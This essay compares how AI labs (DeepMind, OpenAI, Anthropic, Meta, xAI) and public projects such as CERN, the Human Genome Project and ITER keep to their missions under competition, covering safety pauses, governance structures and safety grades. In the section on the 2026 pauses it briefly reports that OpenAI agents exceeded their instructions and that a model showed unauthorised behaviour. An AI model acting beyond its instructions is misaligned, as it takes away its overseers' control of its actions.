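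Hal Hodson (2019), in *DeepMind and Google*, an article for the magazine *1843*, reported that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale, which would put the ethics board in control of any AGI that DeepMind built. This was a major concession on paper, but it gave the board no say over the weaker systems that would come before AGI, and the two sides could disagree about when AGI had arrived.

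Neither company published the agreement or named the board's members. According to Olson, the board met at Musk's SpaceX in 2015 and didn't last. Musk helped found OpenAI that December, so Google had a legitimate reason not to share DeepMind's plans with him. Still, DeepMind's founders had won the board without securing a way to keep it going.

### Seven years of negotiation

DeepMind's leaders then sought a separate legal status. Olson first described the negotiations in a 2021 report for the *Wall Street Journal*, based on accounts from people familiar with them. The leaders had talked to staff about more autonomy as early as 2015. They proposed a partial spin-out and also considered a legal structure that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. In *Supremacy*, Olson writes that they called one version a "global interest company".

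To prepare for independence, DeepMind's founders hired an outside lawyer, and staff drafted ethical rules to keep its technology out of autonomous weapons and surveillance. But DeepMind depended on Google's money. It lost £477 million before tax in 2019, and Olson's sources said the proposed structure made no financial sense for Alphabet, Google's parent, after all it had invested.

Google ended the talks in the spring of 2021, and Hassabis told staff in April that the effort was over. The founders had asked for a check on Google, but he said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

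In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the new principles. He may have changed his mind as the world changed, but the rules that DeepMind's staff had drafted would have made the pledge harder to drop.

DeepMind still served the public after losing the negotiations. In July 2021, a few months after they ended, it released a free database of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, which biologists around the world now use. But the release cost Alphabet little compared with its profits, so it is weak evidence of what Alphabet would do if serving the public were expensive.

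### Bargaining before and after a sale

The timing of the two bargains explains much of the difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that Google expected to gain $5 billion from owning DeepMind and that granting it independence would cost $2 billion. Before the sale, the founders could refuse to sell, so Google would still gain $3 billion by agreeing to independence. After the sale, Google would lose the $5 billion only if the founders and their staff left. If it put the chance of that at 20 percent, refusing independence would cost it $1 billion on average, half the cost of granting it. The founders' position did weaken in this way once Google owned the technology.

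Anthropic's investors, by contrast, chose to buy shares in a company that already had the trust or its predecessor, so they couldn't later claim that the founders had taken control from them. The prospectus also warned buyers that the structure could lead to decisions that hurt the share price, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

Early bargaining isn't enough by itself. OpenAI also set its rules before it raised billions, but it later gave up the caps on investors' returns. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* reports that Anthropic has committed nearly $900 billion to computing. Some of its largest suppliers are also large stockholders. They can't vote the trustees out, but they could charge more or deliver less when contracts are renewed.

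Anthropic's arrangement is also more public than DeepMind's was. DeepMind's agreement was secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had broken it, and they learned that the talks had ended only through a leak. Anthropic's securities filings let anyone compare the trust of 2026 with the plan of 2023, and they make earlier changes easier to trace. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 certificate promised AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", and that later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit.

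Anthropic's structure protects it from outside investors much better than DeepMind's agreement protected DeepMind from Google. The structure offers less protection from the founders, who run the company, hold most of the general votes and probably influence the choice of the seventh director. DeepMind's history is a reason not to rely on founders alone, since Hassabis spent years seeking limits on Google's use of AI and later helped explain why Google was loosening the limits it had set itself.

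## What differently owned laboratories did when caution was costly

If a nonprofit parent or a trust protects a laboratory's purpose, OpenAI and Anthropic should have given up more for safety than Google, Meta and xAI, which have neither. Only decisions in which caution meant losing money or ground to a rival can test this.

### Promises to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards a model would need at each level of dangerous ability. As PC Gamer quotes it, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. The promise to pause didn't depend on what rivals did, although Anthropic warned that it might revise the policy if they made no similar commitments.

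Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also found that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguard. But the company turned some stricter safeguards planned for later models into recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models could pass most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to put some safeguards for later models in place alone, since the RAND Corporation considered the strictest protection against theft of a model "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought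 this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Anthropic has replaced the promise with published safety goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. It also reports on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside reviewers check the reports in some circumstances.

Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause are specific enough for outsiders to check, which counts in its favour. But ambiguous tests are at least as good a reason to pause as to carry on, so they don't explain why Anthropic dropped the promise. Competition explains it better, and Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement. The company dropped the promise before it had forced them to stop anything. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

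OpenAI had loosened its own policy ten months earlier, in April 2025. Its updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers models that could cause severe harm, allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole business at the time, six months before the restructuring, so even OpenAI's strongest form of nonprofit control didn't keep its safety rules independent of its rivals' actions.

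Google DeepMind and Meta also retreated. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reports in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its policy and that Meta weakened its own. Since laboratories with a nonprofit parent, a trust and ordinary stockholders all retreated, a shared pressure is a more likely cause than their ownership.

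OpenAI also reversed itself on advertising, a matter unrelated to dangerous models. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) points out that Altman described advertising as "a last resort" for the company in 2024, and that OpenAI announced personalised ads in January 2026. Ads may pay for free access, which arguably serves the mission. But the announcement came less than three months after the restructuring, and the rule that puts the mission ahead of profit covers only safety and security.

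### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, on the models it was preparing for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also held back its largest planned run. Early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyberattack ability in OpenAI's framework.

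OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs stayed on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. New monitoring added about 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covered. OpenAI also expected staff to stop any activity that set off a serious alarm unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

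A month later OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again, after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions. On 28 September it also said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's unauthorised behaviour.

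OpenAI probably lost some ground as a result. Mowshowitz judged in the autumn that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available, and expected it to stay ahead at least until OpenAI released version 6.2. If that version came soon, OpenAI would have fallen weeks or months behind but kept its place at the frontier.

Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's delay is a counterexample to the idea that caution depends on nonprofit or public ownership, because no trustee or charity there could have insisted on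 it.

Written promises did not predict these decisions well. Anthropic paused some of its training about six months after dropping its promise to pause. OpenAI shelved a model under a policy that would have let it loosen its requirements if a rival had been careless. Both companies kept the freedom to decide case by case and used it cautiously, at least while the incidents were recent.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

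In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and lost the contract. The department then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Abiri writes that officials normally reserve this designation for foreign adversaries and had never before applied it to an American company. Anthropic sued, calling the decision retaliatory and unlawful.

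Abiri credits Anthropic with resisting more forcefully than any major AI company had resisted any government. Yet by several accounts the US military still relied on Claude during its strikes on Iran that March, because it had built the model too deeply into classified systems to remove it quickly. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that the use violated neither of the company's two limits because a human had made the final decision.

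The limits came from a contract. Anthropic has published a 79-page "constitution" for Claude, which tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But the company has said it doesn't necessarily train the models it supplies to the military on that document. An ordinary company could have written the same limits into a contract, although its directors might have worried more about how stockholders would react to losing the business.

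Several competitors were less restrictive. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, and that xAI committed itself to military work "without ideological constraints". Anthropic stands out for keeping two limits and for how much it was willing to lose to keep them.

The US government could hurt Anthropic without owning any of it. In June 2026, in a separate dispute, it cited national security to block the company from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners, then lifted the ban on 30 June, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. A publicly owned American laboratory would have found it much harder to refuse the Pentagon, because the government demanding access would also have been its owner.

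### Who made the decisions

The table lists who took each decision or explained it in public.

| Decision | Form of control at the time | Who took or explained it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ties its safeguards to rivals' conduct, April 2025 | Nonprofit board over the whole business | The company, in its safety policy |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Benefit corporation with a trust | The company, in an announcement |
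| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Benefit corporation with a trust | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| OpenAI pauses training, August 2026 | Benefit corporation under a nonprofit | Its chief executive, Sam Altman |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training, summer 2026 | Benefit corporation with a trust | The company, in an announcement |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Benefit corporation under a nonprofit | Its head of safety systems, after researchers raised concerns |
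| Meta delays Muse, 2026 | Founder | Mark Zuckerberg |

These accounts attribute the decisions to management, and none of them mentions a decision by the OpenAI Foundation, its safety committee or Anthropic's trust. For the pauses, that omission is weak evidence that the overseers had no influence. The safety committee's two earlier requests for delays show that it can act without a public announcement. OpenAI's managers may also have held GPT-6.1 Astra back because they expected the committee to stop it. And overseers have no reason to intervene when managers are already cautious.

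The weakened promises are more informative because they gave the bodies guarding each company's mission an obvious reason to object. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to reject the 2025 clause. Anthropic's trust had less power, since the directors it had chosen didn't form a majority until April 2026, two months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. No public objection from either body is known. Both may have agreed with management's reasons, as a well-informed and public-spirited overseer could.

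The companies differ in whether anyone outside management could intervene. At Google DeepMind, the institute found it unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives. Under Meta's policy, the board has no power over releases, and xAI's policy doesn't specify who decides. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that assesses risks and recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can override it, as Stokel-Walker explains. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have added a body that has some power over the company and whose members don't work for management. That difference comes from how their founders and regulators arranged control, though it had no visible effect on the decisions in the table.

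### What the safety grades show

The institute's index is the broadest independent comparison of the companies' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the evidence came mainly from public documents and that five of the nine companies also answered a survey.

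The table compares the overall scores with those from July 2025. Its last column is a rough average of the 2026 letter grades, excluding those for governance and accountability.

| Company | Overall, 2025 | Overall, 2026 | Governance grade, 2026 | Other five areas, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 (C+) | B | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 (C) | C | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 (C) | C− | 2.0 |
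| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | 1.0 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 (F) | F | 0.5 |

Anthropic and OpenAI come top in the overall ranking, but this is limited evidence for mission-driven ownership because one of the governance indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. A laboratory with a trust or a nonprofit parent therefore earns credit just for having one. Without the governance area, OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks to about 0.1 points. Google DeepMind is a full point ahead of Meta, although both belong to ordinary listed companies whose founders hold much of the voting power. Differences between companies with similar owners can therefore be much larger than the difference between OpenAI and the best of the conventional laboratories.

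The institute's scores for whistleblowing policies show much the same pattern. Out of 10 points, Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta didn't live up to their policies in how they treated critics.

No laboratory did well at preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, the area closest to these laboratories' founding purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, a D+.

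A company that publishes more gives reviewers more to credit, so the grades partly measure openness. Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit how it develops its models, which anyone can download and modify. The grades also predate the summer's attacks and pauses. Because the institute picked companies at or near the frontier, it graded no laboratory that is purely a nonprofit or a public body.

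### Why the comparison can't settle the question

Five companies are too few to show whether a company's structure affects its grades. A random ranking would put the two with mission-driven structures in the top two places one time in ten. A larger sample would still have a selection problem, since founders who care about safety may be more likely to choose unusual structures. But xAI also began as a benefit corporation, so a founder's early interest in such structures doesn't guarantee good grades.

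The laboratories faced different choices. OpenAI held back models strong enough to worry its own researchers, and a company with weaker models would have had less reason to. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also became public, so continuing as before would have been embarrassing. A laboratory that announced no pause may have been careful, lucky or secretive.

Pressure from regulators may also explain some of the laboratories' caution. California and the European Union now expect developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage severe risks, and OpenAI has published a separate document explaining how its practices fit those rules. When Google, Meta or xAI publishes a fuller safety policy, the law may be the reason. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces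 American consumer law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. OpenAI also had a stock-market listing to protect, and investors might have preferred a delay to another scandal.

A better test would compare two laboratories with different owners but equally capable models and similar incidents, where each had to decide privately whether to be cautious. Outsiders would have to learn of those decisions later, from court exhibits or former employees.

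### "Only if the others do too"

In 2026 several laboratories called for a slower pace but declined to slow down alone. When Altman announced the August pause, he asked the industry to agree on common safety standards, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match that. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

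By the time of the July index, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause, and DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The institute objected that these calls depended on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that everyone could verify. The companies hadn't specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

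The laboratories' argument has some merit. Suppose, using invented figures, that a laboratory's next model carries a 10 percent risk of disaster and a long pause would cut that to 5 percent. During the pause, a rival whose model carries a 15 percent risk may take the lead. Pausing then lowers the overall risk only if the chance of losing the lead is below 50 percent. If the rival's model carries an 11 percent risk instead, pausing lowers the overall risk as long as that chance is below about 83 percent. The case for carrying on therefore depends on how reckless the rival is, and the laboratory that wants to carry on makes that judgment.

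Critics think companies can use this argument to excuse too much. The institute's reviewers wrote that making safeguards depend on what competitors do encourages a race to the bottom, and the panel wanted the promise to pause to apply regardless of what rivals did. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said in a comment on the index that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

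OpenAI paused for two weeks in August without any agreement and remained a leading laboratory, which weakens the claim that nobody can slow down alone. The claim may still hold for a pause of a year, during which a company could lose its customers, its staff and the money it needs for computing.

A laboratory that sincerely wants a joint slowdown can work for the laws and inspections that would make one possible. The reviewers rated Anthropic's engagement with policy as generally positive. They described Google DeepMind as "largely uncooperative on policy", despite its chief executive's public concern about the risks. They criticised OpenAI for opposing California's law on frontier AI and for backtracking on a bill in Illinois within a month. OpenAI's nonprofit parent therefore didn't bring the company's lobbying into line with its calls for restraint. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI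 asked California's governor for stronger rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits.

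## CERN and other public research projects under rivalry

The laboratories compared so far all belonged to companies with investors and something to sell. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, has no investors or product, and it has kept to its purpose for more than seventy years. It is hard to say how much public ownership contributed to this, because CERN has rarely had much to gain by doing anything else. The Human Genome Project, also publicly funded, faced a commercial rival, so it is a harder test of public ownership.

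### How CERN works

The original text of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953; FCDO, 1960) limits the laboratory to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". It also bars CERN from involvement in military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. These two rules are much easier to check than a promise to benefit humanity, since a weapons contract or a secret experiment would plainly break them.

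Each member state has one vote on CERN's governing Council. A simple majority settles ordinary matters. Approving the budget takes two thirds of the members voting, and appointing or dismissing a director-general takes two thirds of all members. Every member must accept a change to the convention in writing, so any one of the 25 governments could block the removal of its ban on military work. Delaware law doesn't require unanimous consent to change a public benefit corporation's purpose.

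CERN's director-general and staff may not take instructions from any government, and the member states promise not to try to influence them. Governments steer CERN through the Council, where they approve its programmes and staffing.

Each member's contribution to CERN depends on its national income, averaged over three years. Contributions for 2026 total 1.23 billion Swiss francs, and the CERN Council raised them by only 0.39 percent that year to allow for rising costs.

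| Members | Share of contributions, 2026 | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, United Kingdom, France | 48% | 3 |
| Italy, Spain, Netherlands, Switzerland, Poland | 29% | 5 |
| The other 17 | 23% | 17 |

In principle, the 17 smallest contributors could pass a budget against the wishes of the eight countries that pay for most of it. This would be unwise, because any of those eight could leave. A member's withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice, unless it has committed to a programme for longer. If Germany gave notice early in 2027, it would pay about CHF 500 million more at the current rate before its contributions ended.

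Spain left CERN in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. In May 2009 Austria's science minister announced that his country would leave to spend the money on other research, but the chancellor overruled him within two weeks.

If CERN closed, its member states would divide any surplus in proportion to what they had paid, so CERN's founding convention has no strict nondistribution constraint. But the money would go to national treasuries, not to the delegates who vote on CERN's future.

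### The Web, the papers and Russia

Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web while working at CERN in 1989. On 30 April 1993 CERN put the software in the public domain, giving up any right to charge for it. A few weeks earlier the University of Minnesota had said it would charge some users of Gopher, a similar system that was then more popular. Minnesota is a public university, so public ownership alone doesn't make an institution give its software away.

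CERN's managers probably went further than the convention required when they released the Web, because the duty to publish covers "experimental and theoretical work" and the Web was an office tool. But they gave up less than it now seems, since almost nobody in 1993 expected the Web to be worth a fortune. After the Council approved the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in December 1994, CERN handed development of the Web to others and concentrated on physics. An organisation looking for money or influence would have been more likely to keep the Web and delay the collider.

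CERN has a good record of publishing papers. Its physicists post them online for free, and since 2014 a partnership based at CERN has paid journals to make most particle physics papers free to read. The LHC experiments take longer to release their data, usually waiting about five years before they begin. CERN's convention allows this because it requires results to be made "generally available" but sets no deadline. The delay lets the teams who built the detectors analyse the data first, which gives scientists a reason to spend a decade building one.

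The longest interruption to publishing began after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The big experiments put all their publications on hold, according to *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023), because the physicists couldn't agree on how to list colleagues from Russian institutes. Drafts still went online, and a year later the physicists settled on a phrase that left out the institutes' names.

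The Council went further and let its cooperation agreements lapse with Belarus in June 2024 and with Russia in November 2024, as CERN (2023) had announced. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked at CERN before the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). About 90 found posts in Europe or the United States and could stay, while roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave. CERN and its partners also had to replace CHF 2.3 million a year toward running costs and CHF 50 million in promised equipment.

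Ending cooperation with Russia did not break CERN's convention, which provides for collaboration among European member states. Russia was only an observer. But CERN had worked with Soviet institutes since 1967, through some of the worst years of the Cold War, and several physicists thought that ending the relationship betrayed its tradition of bringing enemies together. Supporters of the decision answered that Russian institutes had endorsed the war in Ukraine and that some did military work.

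The Council also made an exception by keeping its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international body near Moscow that gets nearly 80 percent of its budget and 93 percent of its employees from Russia. The exception is difficult to defend on principle. Physics Today quotes one physicist who values the tie as a channel of communication and others who want CERN to cut it too.

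Governments made these decisions for reasons of foreign policy. They also helped Ukraine, an associate member, by waiving contributions it could no longer afford. In 2022 the full members covered a shortfall of CHF 500,000, according to the CERN Council. Many people would think both decisions right, but the decisions show that members will use CERN for purposes other than physics when they feel strongly enough.

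### Paying for the next collider

In May 2026 CERN's Council chose the Future Circular Collider, a 91-kilometre machine, as its preferred successor to the LHC. It plans to decide by 2028 whether to build it, according to CERN (2026). The first phase would cost about CHF 15 billion, more than twelve years of members' contributions. Swissinfo's *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* outlines how CERN hoped, as of spring 2026, to pay for it.

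| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Members' contributions | CHF 7.5 billion | Expected |
| European Union | CHF 2.7 billion | In a draft budget; Germany objects |
| Private donors | CHF 0.8 billion | Pledged |
| Other donors and non-member states | CHF 4 billion | Not yet found |

The members' share is uncertain, but Banks (2026), in *CERN accepts $1bn in private cash towards Future Circular Collider*, gives an estimate of at least two thirds, which would close more than half of the gap.

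Private donors have agreed to support one of CERN's flagship projects for the first time. They include the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, a fund set up by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, and the entrepreneurs John Elkann and Xavier Niel, according to CERN. Under CERN's convention, a director-general may accept gifts only if their conditions are consistent with the organization's purposes. CERN recently added checks on donors, and its Council looks at the agreements, according to an interview excerpted in Briefly's *What a $1-billion pledge means for CERN's ambitious supercollider plans*.

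The donors would pay about 5 percent of the cost and have no vote. They could still have some influence, because the project is CHF 4 billion short and can't easily afford to lose another 800 million. But they offered to pay for a machine that CERN already wanted, so their gift doesn't show what CERN would do if a donor asked for something else.

The members have far more influence. Germany pays a fifth of the budget and has questioned whether the collider is affordable. Britain's plan to cut its particle physics funding by 30 percent threatens an experiment on the upgraded LHC. In *Regrouping for success*, Fountas (2026), the Council's president, writes that some members asked for a comparison with other options before they could approve the project. The Council agreed to compare the options on paper but not to have CERN develop an alternative in parallel. In October the director-general,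 Mark Thomson, was still touring European capitals to ask for support, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *CERN* (2026), a Greek report on his Financial Times interview.

CERN has rivals, but they're public and slow. China considered building a collider similar to the one CERN is considering, and Fabiola Gianotti, Thomson's predecessor, thought it would have had a good chance of starting first. China then left the collider out of its plan for 2026 to 2030. Banks reports that the collider's supporters will try again in 2030 if CERN hasn't approved its own machine by then. Physicists whose laboratory loses such a race can often work on the winner's machine, but the owners of a company that loses its market rarely have a comparable option.

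A commercial partnership may offer a better test of CERN's openness. Marchandon reports in *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* that CERN and the French AI company Mistral agreed in October 2026 to build Flare, a model trained on simulated particle collisions. The agreement gives Mistral access to one of the world's largest scientific datasets. CERN's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, said the work would serve the whole physics community and "be shared". If physicists elsewhere can eventually download and run the model, CERN will have kept to the spirit of its duty to publish.

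### Why CERN's record can't settle the cause

CERN has published its physics and stayed out of weapons work since 1954. Its treaty may be the reason, but so may its lack of investors, products or commercial rivals. All of these conditions have applied throughout its history, so comparing different periods cannot separate their effects. Other public projects had different combinations of these conditions.

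| Project | Investors | Something to sell | Main rival | Treaty between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | None | Very little | Other public colliders | Yes |
| Human Genome Project | None | Gene data | A company, from 1998 | No |
| ITER (nuclear fusion) | None | Nothing yet | Few until recently | Yes |
| Los Alamos (nuclear weapons) | None | Nothing | Enemy states | No |

CERN's members may never have had a strong reason to break or amend the treaty. Britain and France developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, so they gave up little by keeping CERN out of weapons work. Nor could anyone make money by keeping the Higgs boson secret. If CERN had discovered a cheap new source of energy in 1970, its members might have been less willing to publish the details, and the rule that every member must accept an amendment would have been seriously tested.

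### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a fifteen-year effort to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. The United States planned to spend about $3 billion, and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, paid for most of the British work. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the project's leaders agreed to put new DNA sequences online within 24 hours, free for anyone to use. Scientists who did this gave up the chance to study or patent their data before anyone else saw it.

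In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the equipment maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years for about $300 million and sell access to its database. The publicly funded Human Genome Project had to explain to politicians why it needed more time and much more money, although its budget also covered work on other organisms and new technology.

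| | Before Celera | After Celera |
|---|---|---|
| Finished sequence | 2005 | 2003 |
| Rough draft | No official target | 2001, later moved to spring 2000 |
| Release of new data | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |

The Wellcome Trust responded within days by paying its laboratory near Cambridge to sequence a third of the genome. American agencies concentrated their money on a few large centres. The most important change was that the project now aimed for a rough draft first, instead of finishing the sequence one section at a time as it had before. Some scientists feared that politicians would lose interest once they had a draft to celebrate.

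Celera and the public project announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000. The public draft covered about 90 percent of the genome and had well over 100,000 gaps. By April 2003 the project had reduced the gaps to fewer than 400. It had lowered its standard for a few years but then met the original one ahead of the original schedule, so this was a change of strategy rather than mission drift.

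The public project and Celera discussed joining forces, but the talks had broken down by March 2000. Celera wanted to restrict commercial use of the joint data for up to five years, and the public project's leaders refused and kept their policy of open release. Their refusal left the project at a disadvantage, because Celera could download the public data every day and combine them with its own, while the public project couldn't use Celera's.

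But openness also helped the public project compete. Each gene it released was one that drug companies no longer had to buy from Celera, so its leaders had a tactical reason as well as a principled one to keep their promise. An AI laboratory that delays a model for safety gets no such advantage. Coming second would have embarrassed the public scientists but not ruined them, since they had no investors to repay and most could have used the same machines for other work.

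The project is still the best evidence in this group that publicly funded research can keep a difficult promise while competing with a company. Its funding probably mattered more than its legal form, because it had no treaty or special charter. The Wellcome Trust's money also meant American politicians couldn't shut the whole project down by themselves.

### What Celera's restrictions cost

Celera let academic scientists use its data for free in noncommercial research, but they couldn't pass the data on, and companies had to pay. The economist Heidi Williams measured the effect of these restrictions in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). At the end of 2001, Celera held the sequences of 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. The project sequenced them all by 2003, so Celera's control lasted two years at most.

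Williams compared these genes with others that the public project had sequenced in 2001. For each gene, she counted the papers linking it to a human trait or disease and checked whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test based on it.

| | Genes held by Celera | Genes public from 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene, 2001–2009 | About 1.2 | About 2.1 |
| Share used in a diagnostic test | About 3% | About 5% |

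Celera's genes may have been less interesting, since the public project chose which parts of the genome to sequence first and might have left the least interesting ones until last. Williams therefore accounted for how much scientists had studied each gene before Celera sequenced it. She also followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once they became public. She estimated the loss at 20 to 30 percent, compared with a raw difference of roughly 40 percent, so selection seems to explain only part of the difference.

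The effects of a two-year restriction were thus still visible in 2009. Scientists who start working on one gene tend to stay with it, and later researchers build on what they publish. A laboratory that returns to its mission after a short lapse may leave a similar gap.

Williams measured the harm done by Celera's restrictions, not the net effect of the race, so the study doesn't show that the world would have been better off without the company. The restrictions covered only about 6 percent of known genes, and Celera's challenge may have brought forward the public release of the rest.

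The kind of ownership also matters. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones and found almost no difference in later research. An inventor has to publish a gene's sequence to patent it, whereas Celera's contracts limited who could see and share the data. Restricting access may therefore have done more harm than patenting.

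### ITER

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has a treaty like CERN's and for most of its life had no serious commercial rival. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement in 2006. They expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the machine to start in 2016. Under the schedule ITER proposed in 2024, research would start in 2034 and the main experiments with fusion fuel in 2039. The cost has passed €20 billion, and nobody knows the exact total because the members make most of the parts at their own expense.

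That arrangement explains much of the trouble. Each ITER member wanted its own companies to learn how to build advanced components, so they divided the work among themselves instead of giving it to the cheapest or most experienced supplier. Europe and South Korea, for example, each make sections of the same steel vessel, and the sections must fit together to within millimetres. Engineers found badly shaped joints and cracked cooling pipes in 2022, and repairs took years. ITER's managers have to coordinate seven national agencies they can't command.

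ITER's member governments paid for the same expertise several times because they wanted contracts and skills at home as well as a working reactor. An investor who wanted only the reactor would have objected. ITER has kept its stated purpose, so this duplication is closer to incompetence than to mission drift, although each member acted sensibly from its own point of view.

After invading Ukraine, Russia, a full member of ITER, kept delivering the essential parts it had already agreed to supply. Russia was only an observer at CERN, which could wait for their five-year agreement to expire. The ITER agreement protected the project from the political dispute that interrupted work at CERN, but dividing the supply of parts among members had also slowed the project.

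### When the owner wants something else

Public projects can also lose all their funding. The United States began building the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, an 87-kilometre accelerator that would have been more powerful than the LHC. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after the estimated cost had more than doubled and the government had spent about $2 billion. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, recalls that American physicists were still quietly sad about the cancellation when she began her doctorate a few years later. The project had kept to its purpose, but its owner decided that other things mattered more, and no other government was paying enough of the cost to object.

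Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, shows what a government can ask for when it thinks its survival is at stake. The government owned the laboratory and the University of California ran it from 1943, so neither the owner nor the manager was seeking a profit. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was far from building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly everyone else stayed, and the work sped up.

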